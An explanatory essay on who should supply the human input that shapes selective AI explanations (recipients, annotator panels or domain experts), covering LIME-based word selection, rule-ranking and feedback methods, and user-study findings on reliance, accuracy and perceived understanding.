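# Whose Input Should Shape an AI Explanation: Recipients, Annotator Panels or Domain Experts

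## Why explanations need human input, and who can give it

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who use them. Many of their methods explain an output by listing the parts of the input that most influenced it. These lists can be too long to use, and some entries may mean nothing to a reader, so designers have begun to ask people which entries deserve attention.

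In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then asked people to do the same task with the model's help. One reviewer praised a song by Deanna Durbin, a film star of the 1930s, as one of the great performances of the century, but the model classed the review as negative. Its explanation highlighted the ten words with the highest scores, and the words marked as negative included "this" and "to". The researchers deliberately made the model weak by training it on only 200 reviews, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. It got 85.2% of new reviews right, when the best models of the time reached almost 95%. Even so, somebody has to decide whether words like "this" and "to" stay in the explanation. That could be the person reading it, a group of similar people, or someone who knows the task unusually well.

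An explanation of this kind is feature-based, meaning that it shows how much each part of the input, such as a word, counted towards the model's output. The scores here came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME removes words from the review at random, thousands of times over, and records the model's output for each shortened version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, and a word's weight in the sum is its score. In symbols, LIME looks for the sum g, with no more than K words in it, that makes

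Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where f is the model, z a shortened version of the text and π(z) a number that grows as z gets closer to the original. In the film reviews K was ten.

The scores are estimates that depend on which shortened versions the program happened to draw, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that for some models no weighted sum will be faithful, even close to the original text. LIME and related methods are still in use, and people still find their explanations hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write a commentary on displays from five such methods. With the commentary, their 128 participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Commentary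 gives the reader more to take in, whereas selection gives prominence to some of the reasons and plays down the rest.

### How people select reasons

The case for selecting causes rests on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes as the explanation. One of his examples is a story, a few paragraphs long, about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car. The full causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident, but nobody would list them all to explain it.

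When people pick causes, they favour abnormal ones. The explosion of the Challenger space shuttle needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals explain it better because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. In another story, a Mr Bianchi comes home too late to save his wife, partly because of traffic and partly because he stopped at a bar. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

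Two points in Miller's survey suggest different answers about whom to ask. The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued that selection cannot be arbitrary, since people seem to select in similar ways. If so, one person's choices should serve another fairly well. But selection can also depend on point of view. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to take the side of the truck driver's family instead of Mr Jones's, the participants more often mentally undid the driver's actions than Mr Jones's, although the facts were the same.

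Lai and colleagues drew three goals for AI explanations from this literature: relevance, abnormality and changeability. An explanation designed for relevance emphasises the reasons the reader would consider important to the task, so someone judging a film review sees "masterpiece" or "annoying" and is not distracted by "to". One designed for abnormality emphasises the reasons the reader would find surprising, so an engineer looking for faults in the same model would want "to" at the top of the list. One designed for changeability emphasises what a person can act on, so a rejected loan applicant learns about frequent credit enquiries before income. Whether a word should be highlighted therefore depends on the explanation's goal, and a designer who asks people "which words matter?" without settling the goal first will collect answers to different questions.

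### Three sources of input

An explanation that follows human input in this way is called a selective explanation, and elicitation is any procedure for getting that input from people, such as having them mark words. Lai and colleagues described three groups a designer can get input from.

The most direct choice is the recipient, the person who will read and use the explanation. Recipients know their own needs, but they have to provide the input themselves, and not everyone has the time.

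With an annotator panel, recipients don't have to give input themselves. The designer pools input from a group of people who resemble them and gives every recipient the same selective explanation. This approach relies on the shared-preference assumption, which is that people doing the same task want roughly the same things from an explanation. Hesslow's observation supports this assumption, but the story of Mr Jones counts against it.

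Some recipients cannot say what they need. A person who knows little about credit risk, for example, may be unable to tell which facts in a file are relevant and which are odd. For such cases, Lai and colleagues proposed a domain expert, someone skilled in the task, as a model of the ideal user whose input would improve the explanation for everybody. They ran experiments with recipients and with a panel, but left domain experts to later work. They also warned that each choice could introduce its own biases and would need testing for each application.

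Domain experts, such as radiologists and loan officers, are different people from AI experts. Miller argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user, and he borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe leaving the matter to them. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers some support. It asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate twelve qualities of an explanation, from 1 to 5, for several uses. For the task of adjusting how a system behaves, users rated personalization (an explanation fitted to one's own needs and preferences) at 4.09, while specialists rated it at 2.94. The gap may partly reflect the applications each group had in mind, since the specialists were thinking about five and the users about one. It is still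 large, and it concerns the quality that human input is supposed to supply.

### What counts as a better explanation

A claim that one source gives better explanations than another must specify what they are better at. Studies of explanations measure at least six things. Decision accuracy is the share of cases that people get right with the AI's help. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Tested understanding is how well people perform a task that requires understanding the model, usually predicting its output on new cases, while felt understanding is how well they think they understand it. Satisfaction is whether they like the explanation and would choose it again. Workload is the effort they report or spend, and it should include the effort of giving input as well as reading the explanation.

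Over-reliance is one cell of a table that Lai and colleagues used to sort every decision a person makes with an AI's advice:

| | AI answer is right | AI answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person agrees** | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| **Person disagrees** | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

For a task with two possible answers, the table fixes the relation between reliance and accuracy. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people reject right answers at a rate u and accept wrong ones at a rate o, then

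accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o).

A person who agrees with everything is as accurate as the AI and has an over-reliance of 100%. The formula also gives a reason for caution about laboratory results, because researchers often include many wrong AI answers in their tests to have something to observe. Cutting over-reliance by ten points adds five points of accuracy when half the AI's answers are wrong, but only 1.5 points when the AI is right 85% of the time.

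Explanations can make people accept right advice more often without helping them reject wrong advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the gain must have come from people accepting right answers more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 320 people who predicted strangers' incomes or students' exam results with a language model's help. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the model more often, but none of the explanations made them more accurate, and further analysis suggested that much of the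 extra agreement was with the model's wrong answers.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded some percentage, and gave them advice from a simulated AI. The AI's explanation either listed the ingredients it had recognized or showed four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both types, 63% preferred the list. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right answer 48% of the time with the list and 63% of the time with the plates. Another 183 people were asked to predict what the AI would say, which is the standard test of understanding. They scored 64% with either type, and most of them preferred the plates, unlike the first group. The prediction test therefore failed to detect a difference that affected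 how well people made decisions with the AI's advice.

People can also overestimate how well they understand a model. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt that they understood a model after reading its explanations but then predicted its decisions badly. People do seem to be more satisfied with shorter explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes a study of 100 participants by Narayanan and colleagues, which found that larger explanations slowed people down and satisfied them less.

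Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and pointed out that the two-by-two table does not record what the person would have answered alone. Someone who agrees with a right answer may have been persuaded by the explanation or may have already known the answer. Researchers usually address this by collecting a first answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on lay participants or crowd workers, so the behaviour of radiologists and loan officers remains largely unmeasured.

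### Selection and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. By LIME's estimate, "this" and "to" contributed to the verdict on the Durbin review. An explanation that omits them makes the model look more sensible than it was and removes a clue that the verdict was wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a starker example. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of unseen messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a coincidence in the collection that would not hold elsewhere. Anyone asked which words are relevant to religion would remove "Posting" from the explanation, and so remove the evidence of the fault.

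In the survey by Liao and colleagues, both specialists and users rated faithfulness highest overall, at 4.30 and 4.38 on average. Compactness, roughly the quality that selection improves, came near the bottom, at 3.45 and 2.98. This is some evidence against selective explanations, but the ratings varied with the use. For auditing a model, faithfulness averaged 4.66 across the two groups, far above any other criterion. For finding out what a system can and cannot do, it averaged 4.10, slightly below ease of understanding at 4.24. The samples were small and respondents were judging imagined situations, but the pattern is plausible, because an auditor needs the whole record and a newcomer may not.

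Deleting the reasons that people reject gives the cleanest display but hides part of what the model did. Lai and colleagues greyed them out instead. A reader who sees a greyed-out "to" can tell that the word influenced the model's verdict and that people would not have counted it as a reason. The psychologist Denis Hilton, in work that Miller reviews, similarly distinguished pushing a cause into the background, where it remains a cause, from discounting it as a cause. Greying out a word only pushes it into the background, whereas a reader who never sees the word may well assume it was not a cause. Where faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, Lai and colleagues suggested leaving the original explanation untouched and adding a second highlight to the reasons that people endorse.

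Older evidence argues against simply deleting words. Kulesza and colleagues, also in Miller's survey, varied how true and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were. Participants liked the true but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often. The researchers advised making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, though avoiding overwhelm conflicts with the other two aims. Greying words out is a compromise, but readers can more easily overlook a pale word than a bright one, even when that word exposes a problem with the model.

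Human input also has a limit, however the explanation is displayed. People who say which words matter in a film review draw on what they know about reviews, and have no special knowledge of what the model did. If LIME scored a word wrongly, their answers can make the explanation seem more sensible without making it more accurate.

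## How a few answers are turned into an explanation

An AI system may have to explain its output on thousands of cases, but people have time to comment on only a few. A designer who wants human input to shape every explanation must therefore apply those few answers to new cases. Lai and colleagues' film-review system did this in five steps, two of which changed when a panel gave the input instead of the recipient.

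| Step | What happens in the film-review system | What changes when a panel answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose sample cases | A program picks ten reviews | Nothing |
| Ask | The recipient says which words matter in each review | Panel members answer instead |
| Fit a model of preferences | A small model learns to tell relevant words from irrelevant ones | The model learns from the majority's answers, and one model serves everybody |
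| Apply it to new cases | The model judges each highlighted word in a new review | Nothing |
| Display the result | The program greys out the words that the model judged irrelevant | Nothing |

Faults in the unchanged steps affect the explanation no matter who gives the answers. A designer who overlooks one could easily blame the recipients or the panel for it.

### Choosing the sample cases

A person who comments on ten randomly chosen reviews may spend much of the effort on words that rarely come up again. Lai and colleagues avoided this with SP-LIME, a selection procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published alongside LIME. It first gives every word w an importance,

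I(w) = √(Σ |LIME score of w|),

where the sum runs over the training reviews. It then looks for the ten reviews whose explanations together contain the greatest total importance, counting each word only once. The program builds this set one review at a time and always takes the review that adds the most.

Suppose "waste" has an importance of 4, "great" 3 and "plot" 1. Choosing a review whose explanation contains "waste" and "great" adds 7 to the total. After that, another review with the same two words adds nothing, while one with "plot" adds 1. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes the drawback that LIME has to explain every candidate review before the program can choose. This takes computing time but no human effort.

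The sentiment model had classified eight of the ten chosen reviews correctly, which is close to its overall accuracy. That left only two reviews in which people could point out words that had caused an error. For explanations that aim at abnormality, Lai and colleagues suggested choosing more cases that the model gets wrong. The best sample depends on the explanation's goal, even when the answers come from the same source.

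### Two ways of asking

The question to ask people also depends on the goal. For an engineer looking for faults, Lai and colleagues suggested asking which features the model should not rely on. They recommended having people pick or rank features and advised against asking for exact amounts, because people's own reasons rarely include numbers.

They then compared two elicitation formats, with about 40 people using each. In the open-ended format, people read a review and wrote down the words they thought were important for judging it. In the critique format, they saw the words that the AI's explanation had highlighted and clicked "agree" or "disagree" for each one. With ten highlighted words in each of ten reviews, each person gave about 100 labels. In one sample review, which recommended a cheap science-fiction film to anyone who wanted to laugh at it, the highlighted words were "not", "bad",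 "good", "movie", "fun", "overall", "cheesy", "was", "annoying" and "watch".

People who critiqued the highlights endorsed 51.9 different words on average. People in the open-ended group, who wrote down their own words, produced 11.1, or little more than one new word per review. That is about a fifth as many, even though they could choose any word in the review and the critique group could endorse only words that LIME had highlighted.

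The ten words that the open-ended group chose most often were all positive, including "masterpiece", "amazing", "enjoyable" and "heart". The critique group's top ten included "annoying", "waste" and "worst". Lai and colleagues did not establish why the open-ended group neglected negative words, but a model trained on words of praise has little information for recognizing a complaint.

An earlier experiment by Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found a similar pattern with tabular data. Participants taught a model to predict whether somebody earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the model's prediction, and most of their comments concerned the person's job. Another twelve also saw a bar chart of the five features that had counted most, and they commented on a wider range of features. In 81 comments, this second group asked to change a feature's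 weight, for example because being married counted for too much. In 28, they wanted to remove a feature, reverse the direction of its effect or add one. Only one participant proposed a feature that was missing from the chart.

The display seems to have reminded people of features they would otherwise have ignored, while keeping their attention on the ones it showed. However, the chart group also had an extra text box to fill in, which could explain some of the difference, and 24 people is a small sample. Ghai and colleagues also found that participants who knew little about incomes accepted more wrong predictions when they saw the chart than when they saw the prediction alone. A critique written after seeing the model's reasons can therefore contain some of the model's opinion as well as the person's.

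The "disagree" answers in the film-review study had a different problem, because each could mean either that the word was irrelevant or that it was relevant but outweighed by the rest of the review. People tended to reject words that pointed against the review's overall sentiment, even when the explanation coloured them correctly. For example, someone who reads the science-fiction review as a recommendation may click "disagree" for "annoying", although it clearly signals dislike and is therefore relevant to judging sentiment. The wording of the question probably encouraged this, because people had to judge whether each word was an "important indicator supporting the given side of prediction", which combines the word's relevance with its direction.

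Lai and colleagues therefore trained on the "agree" answers and did not treat "disagree" as proof that a word was irrelevant. A designer could instead ask separate questions about relevance and direction, but that would double the number of clicks.

### The belief prediction model

The next step is to learn from these answers which words the recipient would find relevant in reviews that nobody has marked. Lai and colleagues call the small model that does this a belief prediction model. Theirs was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

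P(word is relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β · v))

Here v is a list of 100 numbers that represents the word, β is a list of 100 weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts β and b so that the words people endorsed get high probabilities.

The lists of numbers came from GloVe, an existing collection of word vectors computed from how often words appear near each other in large bodies of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so when someone endorses "annoying", the model will tend to give "irritating" a higher probability too, even if that word appeared in none of the ten reviews. In this way, 100 labels can cover a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

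A model of this kind also needs examples of irrelevant words. Since "disagree" was unreliable and the open-ended format gave no negative answers, the program randomly drew words the person had not selected in the ten reviews, as many as the person had endorsed. Most words in a review are like "the" or "was", so most draws are harmless. But a relevant word can also be labelled irrelevant in the training data if the person left it out because they didn't think of it, because LIME had not highlighted it, or because it supported the opposite conclusion.

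Half the words used for training were endorsed and half were unselected. On average, this gave about 104 training examples per person in the critique group and about 22 per person in the open-ended group. Lai and colleagues chose logistic regression because simple models can learn from little data, but 22 words are very few for setting 100 weights.

The errors show in the words the system greyed out most often. For the open-ended group, these included "best" and "like", which Lai and colleagues took as a sign of poorer input. But the critique group's list included "bad", and both lists included "not" and "no". A common word may rank high on such a list even if the system greys it out only occasionally, so "bad" may have stayed highlighted in most reviews. Still, someone judging a review has good reason to notice "not" and "bad".

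Another limitation is that the model gives a word the same probability wherever it occurs. The science-fiction review calls the film "a good movie" for people who want something cheesy and "not a good movie" for people who want something serious, but the model cannot distinguish these two uses of "good". Lai and colleagues acknowledged this simplification and suggested using word vectors that take the surrounding text into account.

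When a new review arrives, LIME picks its ten words as before, and the belief prediction model determines which of them to grey out. The model cannot highlight a word that LIME left out, so a word that a person volunteers has an effect only if that word, or one like it, is among LIME's ten. This removes much of the advantage of the open-ended format.

The Deanna Durbin review shows how much the format can matter. The explanation based on one participant's freely chosen words kept "this" and "to" highlighted as negative, while the one based on another participant's critiques greyed them out. Both participants were recipients, and both explanations started from the same LIME scores. One pair of examples cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests keeping the format the same when comparing sources. If recipients write down words while a panel critiques highlights, the comparison will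 mix the effect of the source with the effect of the format.

Lai and colleagues formed their panel by reusing the answers of everyone in the critique group and taking the majority view of each word. The panel had answered questions about the same ten reviews as any single recipient, so pooling the answers could make the labels more reliable but could not provide labels for more words. A majority vote also could not remove a habit that most members shared, such as rejecting words that pointed against the review's sentiment.

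### Ranking rules

Lai and colleagues expected their approach, which uses single words, to be harder to apply to tables than to text, because a feature's effect can change with its value. For example, a very low income and a very high one are values of the same feature but can have opposite effects. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses if-then rules in which each condition specifies a range. Users rank whole rules and don't have to say which features matter.

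The method starts with a trained neural network and a program that searches the data for rules matching the network's outputs. For a given case, the program collects every rule whose conditions fit the case and whose conclusion agrees with the network. There may be 50 or more of these, which is too many to read. The user ranks a few, and the program looks for a scoring formula that would produce the same ranking. It then uses the formula to score all the rules and shows the user the highest-scoring ones.

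The score of a rule r is

U(r) = Σ w(j) + w(s) · support + w(c) · confirmation − w(l) · length,

where the first sum runs over the features that appear in the rule's conditions. Support is the share of all cases that fit both the conditions and the conclusion. Confirmation is the share of cases with the rule's outcome that fit its conditions, minus the same share among cases with the other outcome. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest possible number. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to one.

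If the user ranks the rules r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, from best to worst, the program has to find weights for which

U(r₁) ≥ U(r₂) + ε, U(r₂) ≥ U(r₃) + ε, …

and for which ε is as large as possible. Since U is a weighted sum, every line is a linear inequality in the weights, and the task is a standard problem in linear programming. The number ε is the smallest gap between neighbouring rules in the user's ranking. Making it large keeps the solution away from near-ties that a small change in the weights would reverse.

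Greco and colleagues illustrate this with a tissue sample that a network trained on breast-cancer data had classed as benign. They count 16 rules that fit the sample, although their table lists only 15. A simulated user ranked ten of them. The user's favourite rule had conditions on the uniformity of cell size, the uniformity of cell shape and bare nuclei. The linear program gave cell size a weight of 0.227, normal nucleoli 0.192, confirmation 0.180 and cell shape 0.143, and gave bare nuclei, support and length no weight. The favourite rule, with a confirmation of 0.852, therefore scored

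0.227 + 0.143 + 0.180 × 0.852 ≈ 0.52.

One of the rules that the user had not ranked had a condition on normal nucleoli in place of cell shape, and a confirmation of 0.798. It scored

0.227 + 0.192 + 0.180 × 0.798 ≈ 0.56

and went straight to the top. A second unranked rule, on clump thickness, cell size and normal nucleoli, came third with 0.51. Because the user was simulated, Greco and colleagues could compare this with the user's true preferences. The true top five contained the same five rules, including both of the new ones. Over the whole list, the two printed rankings differ only in three swaps of neighbouring rules. That corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order, although the paper gives the figure as 0.41.

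The fitted weights were much less accurate than the ranking. The simulated user's true weights were 0.114 for support, 0.157 for length and 0.003 for confirmation, whereas the fitted weights were 0, 0 and 0.180. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.30. Greco and colleagues do not consider the mix-up of support and confirmation a problem, because the two tend to rise and fall together. In this example they are proportional, with every listed rule having a confirmation about 1.55 times its support. This always happens when rules have no exceptions in the data, since confirmation then equals support divided by the share of cases with the outcome they predict. A person's ranking of such rules cannot show which of the two they care about. A system like this could therefore recommend good rules and still misinform users about their own priorities.

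Greco and colleagues also tried a second way to choose the weights in their main experiments, which used two sets of customer records and one of credit applications. They averaged 10,000 sets of weights that all reproduced the user's ranking. This came slightly closer to the true preferences, while maximizing the gap moved more unranked rules above the user's favourite (5.37 against 4.60 on the telecoms data). Accuracy improved as users ranked more rules, up to about 12 to 14. They recommend 7 to 12 to balance accuracy and effort.

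All the users in these experiments were simulated. A program drew their weights at random, put them into the same formula that the method fits, and ranked the rules without error. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover preferences of the form it assumes, but not whether real preferences have that form. A doctor might value a condition on cell size or one on cell shape but find a rule with both repetitive, and a sum of separate weights cannot express this. It also cannot express distrust of a feature, because the lowest weight a disliked condition can get is zero.

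Real people also contradict themselves, and if no weights reproduce a person's ranking, the linear program has no solution with a positive gap. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, Grillo and Zappalà (2026) criticize related methods for treating a person's answers as fixed constraints, and note that the mental burden grows quickly with the number of items to rank. Their method treats each answer as uncertain evidence and collects answers over several short sessions. It still performed well when answers were inconsistent, but those answers were simulated too.

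Rankings are also harder to pool than votes on words. Suppose three panel members rank three rules as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of weights can satisfy all three majorities, so a designer who wanted to use a panel's rankings in PREF-XAI would need some way to combine them other than majority vote on each pair.

The methods also differ in how much they reuse a person's answers. Lai and colleagues applied one set of answers to reviews the person had never seen, while Greco and colleagues used each ranking only to order the remaining rules for the same case. The weights might carry over to other cases, but until somebody tests this, a user may have to rank several rules for every decision they want explained.

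### Revising an explanation through feedback

Marking words and ranking rules both affect which of the model's reasons an explanation emphasizes. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback mainly to change how a written explanation presents those reasons. The system explains predictions of diabetes risk and loan default. Existing methods calculate how much each feature affected the prediction and which changes would have reversed it, and a language model turns the results into prose.

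Four numbers between 0 and 1 set how technical the text is, how wordy it is, how deeply it analyses how factors interact, and how much practical advice it gives. The starting values come from a stock persona, such as a patient or a clinician, so the designer's idea of a typical recipient shapes the first version before the actual recipient has said anything.

The program checks each draft before showing it. It compares the numbers in the text with the original calculations and checks that the text mentions every feature that would have to change to reverse the prediction. A language model also scores the style against the four target numbers. If the draft fails a check, the program sends a description of the problem to the writing model, which generates another version, up to ten times.

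The recipient then comments in ordinary language. Another language-model step translates the comment into a change Δ, between −1 and 1, for each of the four numbers, and the program updates them:

new value = old value + 0.2 × Δ,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If the technical level is 0.8 and a patient complains about jargon, Δ might be −1, which would lower the level to 0.6. The system writes a new version to match and repeats the process until the recipient is satisfied. It then keeps the four numbers for that person's later explanations.

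With one of the two language models that Vineis and colleagues tested, checking and rewriting raised the share of diabetes explanations that matched the requested style from 39% on a single attempt to 94%. Some improvement was to be expected because the system retries until a draft passes, and a language model did the scoring. The check on numbers is stricter than the style check, but it cannot detect a sentence that quotes the right figure and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

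The evidence on human feedback is thin. Three evaluators played assigned personas and commented until the text suited the role. They succeeded in 75% of the diabetes runs, after an average of 2.33 rounds, and in all of the loan runs, after an average of 2.0. Two rounds can move each number by at most 0.4, so the starting values were probably not far from the targets. In a separate survey, 17 people, also playing personas, rated the style, and their ratings matched the intended level best for technicality and worst for depth. These tests suggest that people can steer a text towards an assigned style, but they don't show whether a patient knows which style would help. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models play the readers and choose between finished versions of a fact-checking explanation instead of writing comments.

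PONTE's completeness check also limits what feedback can achieve. Suppose a loan applicant says they cannot raise their income. The system can give less advice or word it differently, but if a higher income was among the changes that would have reversed the decision, the text still has to mention it. This keeps the explanation faithful but leaves the applicant with a reason they cannot act on. A selective explanation focused on what the applicant can change would play that reason down.

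## Asking the recipient: control, effort and uneven input

Recipients who give input do extra work to get an explanation that fits their own view of the task. Lai and colleagues measured both the extra work and the fit in Study 1, the first of their two experiments with the film-review system. They recruited 118 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned about 40 to each of three groups. One group gave no input and saw LIME's original explanations. The other two gave input on the same ten reviews, one in the open-ended format and the other in the critique format.

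Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews, half of them positive, with the AI's verdict and explanation on the screen. People who had given input saw selective explanations based on their own answers. The AI was wrong about ten of the reviews, an error rate more than three times its usual one.

The table shows how the groups differed. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

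| Measure | Effect of giving input |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the AI | Higher in both groups that gave input (p < 0.05) |
| Felt understanding of the AI | Higher in the critique group (p < 0.05), borderline in the open-ended group (p = 0.05) |
| Mental demand | Higher in both groups that gave input (p < 0.05) |
| Time spent on the 20 reviews | Somewhat shorter, especially in the open-ended group (p = 0.06) |
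| Accuracy | No significant difference (p = 0.09) |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |

People who gave input found the AI's information more helpful and the task easier, and they were more willing to use the AI to choose films. They also found the work more mentally demanding, though not more stressful. The time in the table covers only judging the 20 new reviews, not giving the input. Participants commented on one review for every two they later judged, which is a lot of effort for a little help. Someone who went on to use the system for thousands of reviews would hardly notice the initial effort, but the experiment was too short to show whether the benefits would last.

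The open-ended group had the highest over-reliance and the lowest accuracy of the three, so the p-value of 0.06 for over-reliance is not near-significant evidence that giving input helps. Lai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the group gave so little input, only about a fifth as many words as the critique group. On the Deanna Durbin review, for example, people in the open-ended group were more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdict.

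The accuracy results are also hard to interpret because mistakes clustered on two of the 20 reviews. Selective explanations reduced errors on those two and increased them on others, most clearly in the open-ended group. The average therefore depended heavily on which difficult reviews were in the set. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this, because they would have judged the same reviews. Lai and colleagues had fixed the set to reduce random variation and later described this as a limitation. When they tested a panel's input, accuracy improved significantly with randomly drawn reviews but not with these 20. They did not repeat Study 1 with random reviews, so it remains unclear whether recipients' own input makes them more accurate.

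There is some reason to expect it could. When the AI was wrong, greying words out raised the share of remaining highlights that pointed to the right answer, in both groups that gave input. Using their ordinary sense of what matters in a film review, people had removed some of the words behind the AI's mistakes. Recipients who know little about a task may not be able to do this.

### The effect of having control

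With a panel's input, people still felt they understood the AI better, but they no longer found it more useful. Lai and colleagues concluded that the higher usefulness ratings in Study 1 came from giving input and having control over the explanations. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two experiments. Participants who gave input also had more practice, since they had read ten more reviews than the group that gave none. A cleaner test would ask people for input but not use it in the explanations.

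Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran something close to that test. In each of two experiments, 180 people checked 20 emails that a simple model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Half the participants saw an explanation that highlighted three influential words. Some participants could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct each label, and some could name three words the model should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would use it after the twentieth email, but never applied it during the study. Any effect of feedback on people's opinions therefore came from giving it and expecting the model to use it.

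In the first experiment, the model was right only 76.5% of the time. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while explanations increased frustration and reduced trust. Participants who saw the model's poor reasons but could do nothing about them had an especially bad experience. In the second experiment, the model was right 94.4% of the time, and feedback did not significantly change frustration. Asking people for important words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust, compared with neither asking nor explaining. Control seems to matter most when people can see that a model needs correcting. This may help explain the ratings in Study 1, where the AI was wrong about half the reviews.

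People also expected a lot from their feedback. In the experiment with the weaker model, 82% of those who had given feedback thought the model would now correctly classify an email it had previously misclassified. So did 53% of those who had given none, some of whom believed that the model would learn from its mistakes unaided. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback after the study, the suggested words raised the model's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and the corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. But people had become less frustrated and more trusting before the model used any of the feedback. A feedback button that did nothing might have had the same effect on them, at least for a while. Higher ratings from recipients who give input are therefore weak evidence that the input has improved their explanations.

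### Learning from behaviour instead of questions

A system can also adapt to a recipient without asking anything, by trying different explanations and recording how well the person does with each. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built such a system for Quizbowl, a trivia game. Players hear or read a question one word at a time, with clues that go from hardest to easiest. They can interrupt to answer, but they get only one attempt and lose points if they are wrong, so they have to judge when to risk an answer.

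In the experiments, an AI displayed its best guess throughout each question, and the player decided whether and when to use it. The system could add several kinds of explanation:

- the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from the AI's training data
- highlights on the important words in the question, in the similar questions or in both
- a suggestion to answer now or wait, which Feng and Boyd-Graber call Autopilot.

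These options gave 20 possible displays, and the system chose one at the start of each question. Its selections were coarser than those in the film-review system because it switched whole types of explanation on or off rather than judging individual words.

Choosing a display is an example of what computer scientists call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB, which in its usual form chooses the option with the highest value of

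θ · x + α √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x).

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the situation and the option. In Quizbowl it covered the question, the AI's confidence, the player's record and the highlights on display. The first term is the predicted score, with weights θ that the program learns from earlier questions. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A summarizes what the program has already tried, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar combinations and shrinks as the program tries them. The constant α sets how much the program experiments.

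The program tried to raise a score called expected wins. This score gives more credit for early answers, using weights estimated from past games, because a player who answers early is more likely to beat an opponent. A correct answer is worth 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

Twenty crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 60 questions alone. Twenty trivia enthusiasts played a tournament of 144 new questions against each other. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared the adaptive display with showing every explanation, a random selection, or only the Autopilot suggestion. Some crowdworkers saw no explanations. The researchers also calculated how the AI would have scored if it had followed Autopilot without a human player.

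The adaptive display gave the highest total of any arrangement with a human player, in both groups. Experts who used it beat the AI playing alone, and their lead over experts who saw every explanation grew as the game went on. Crowdworkers who used it only matched the AI, and did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation. In both groups, players who saw just the Autopilot suggestion scored below the AI, so they did not always follow its advice, and on balance they lost points by departing from it.

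These results are promising, but the samples were small. If the crowdworkers were spread evenly over the five arrangements, each had four people, and one unusually good player could have changed the ranking. The paper presents the scores as curves and does not report significance tests for the differences.

Players didn't have to answer questions about explanations, but to learn which displays work, the system has to show some that don't while the person is making real decisions. Its ranking of the explanations became stable only after the experts had played about 60 questions, as many as a crowdworker played in total. In a trivia game, unhelpful displays may lose the player a few points, but in radiology they could harm patients.

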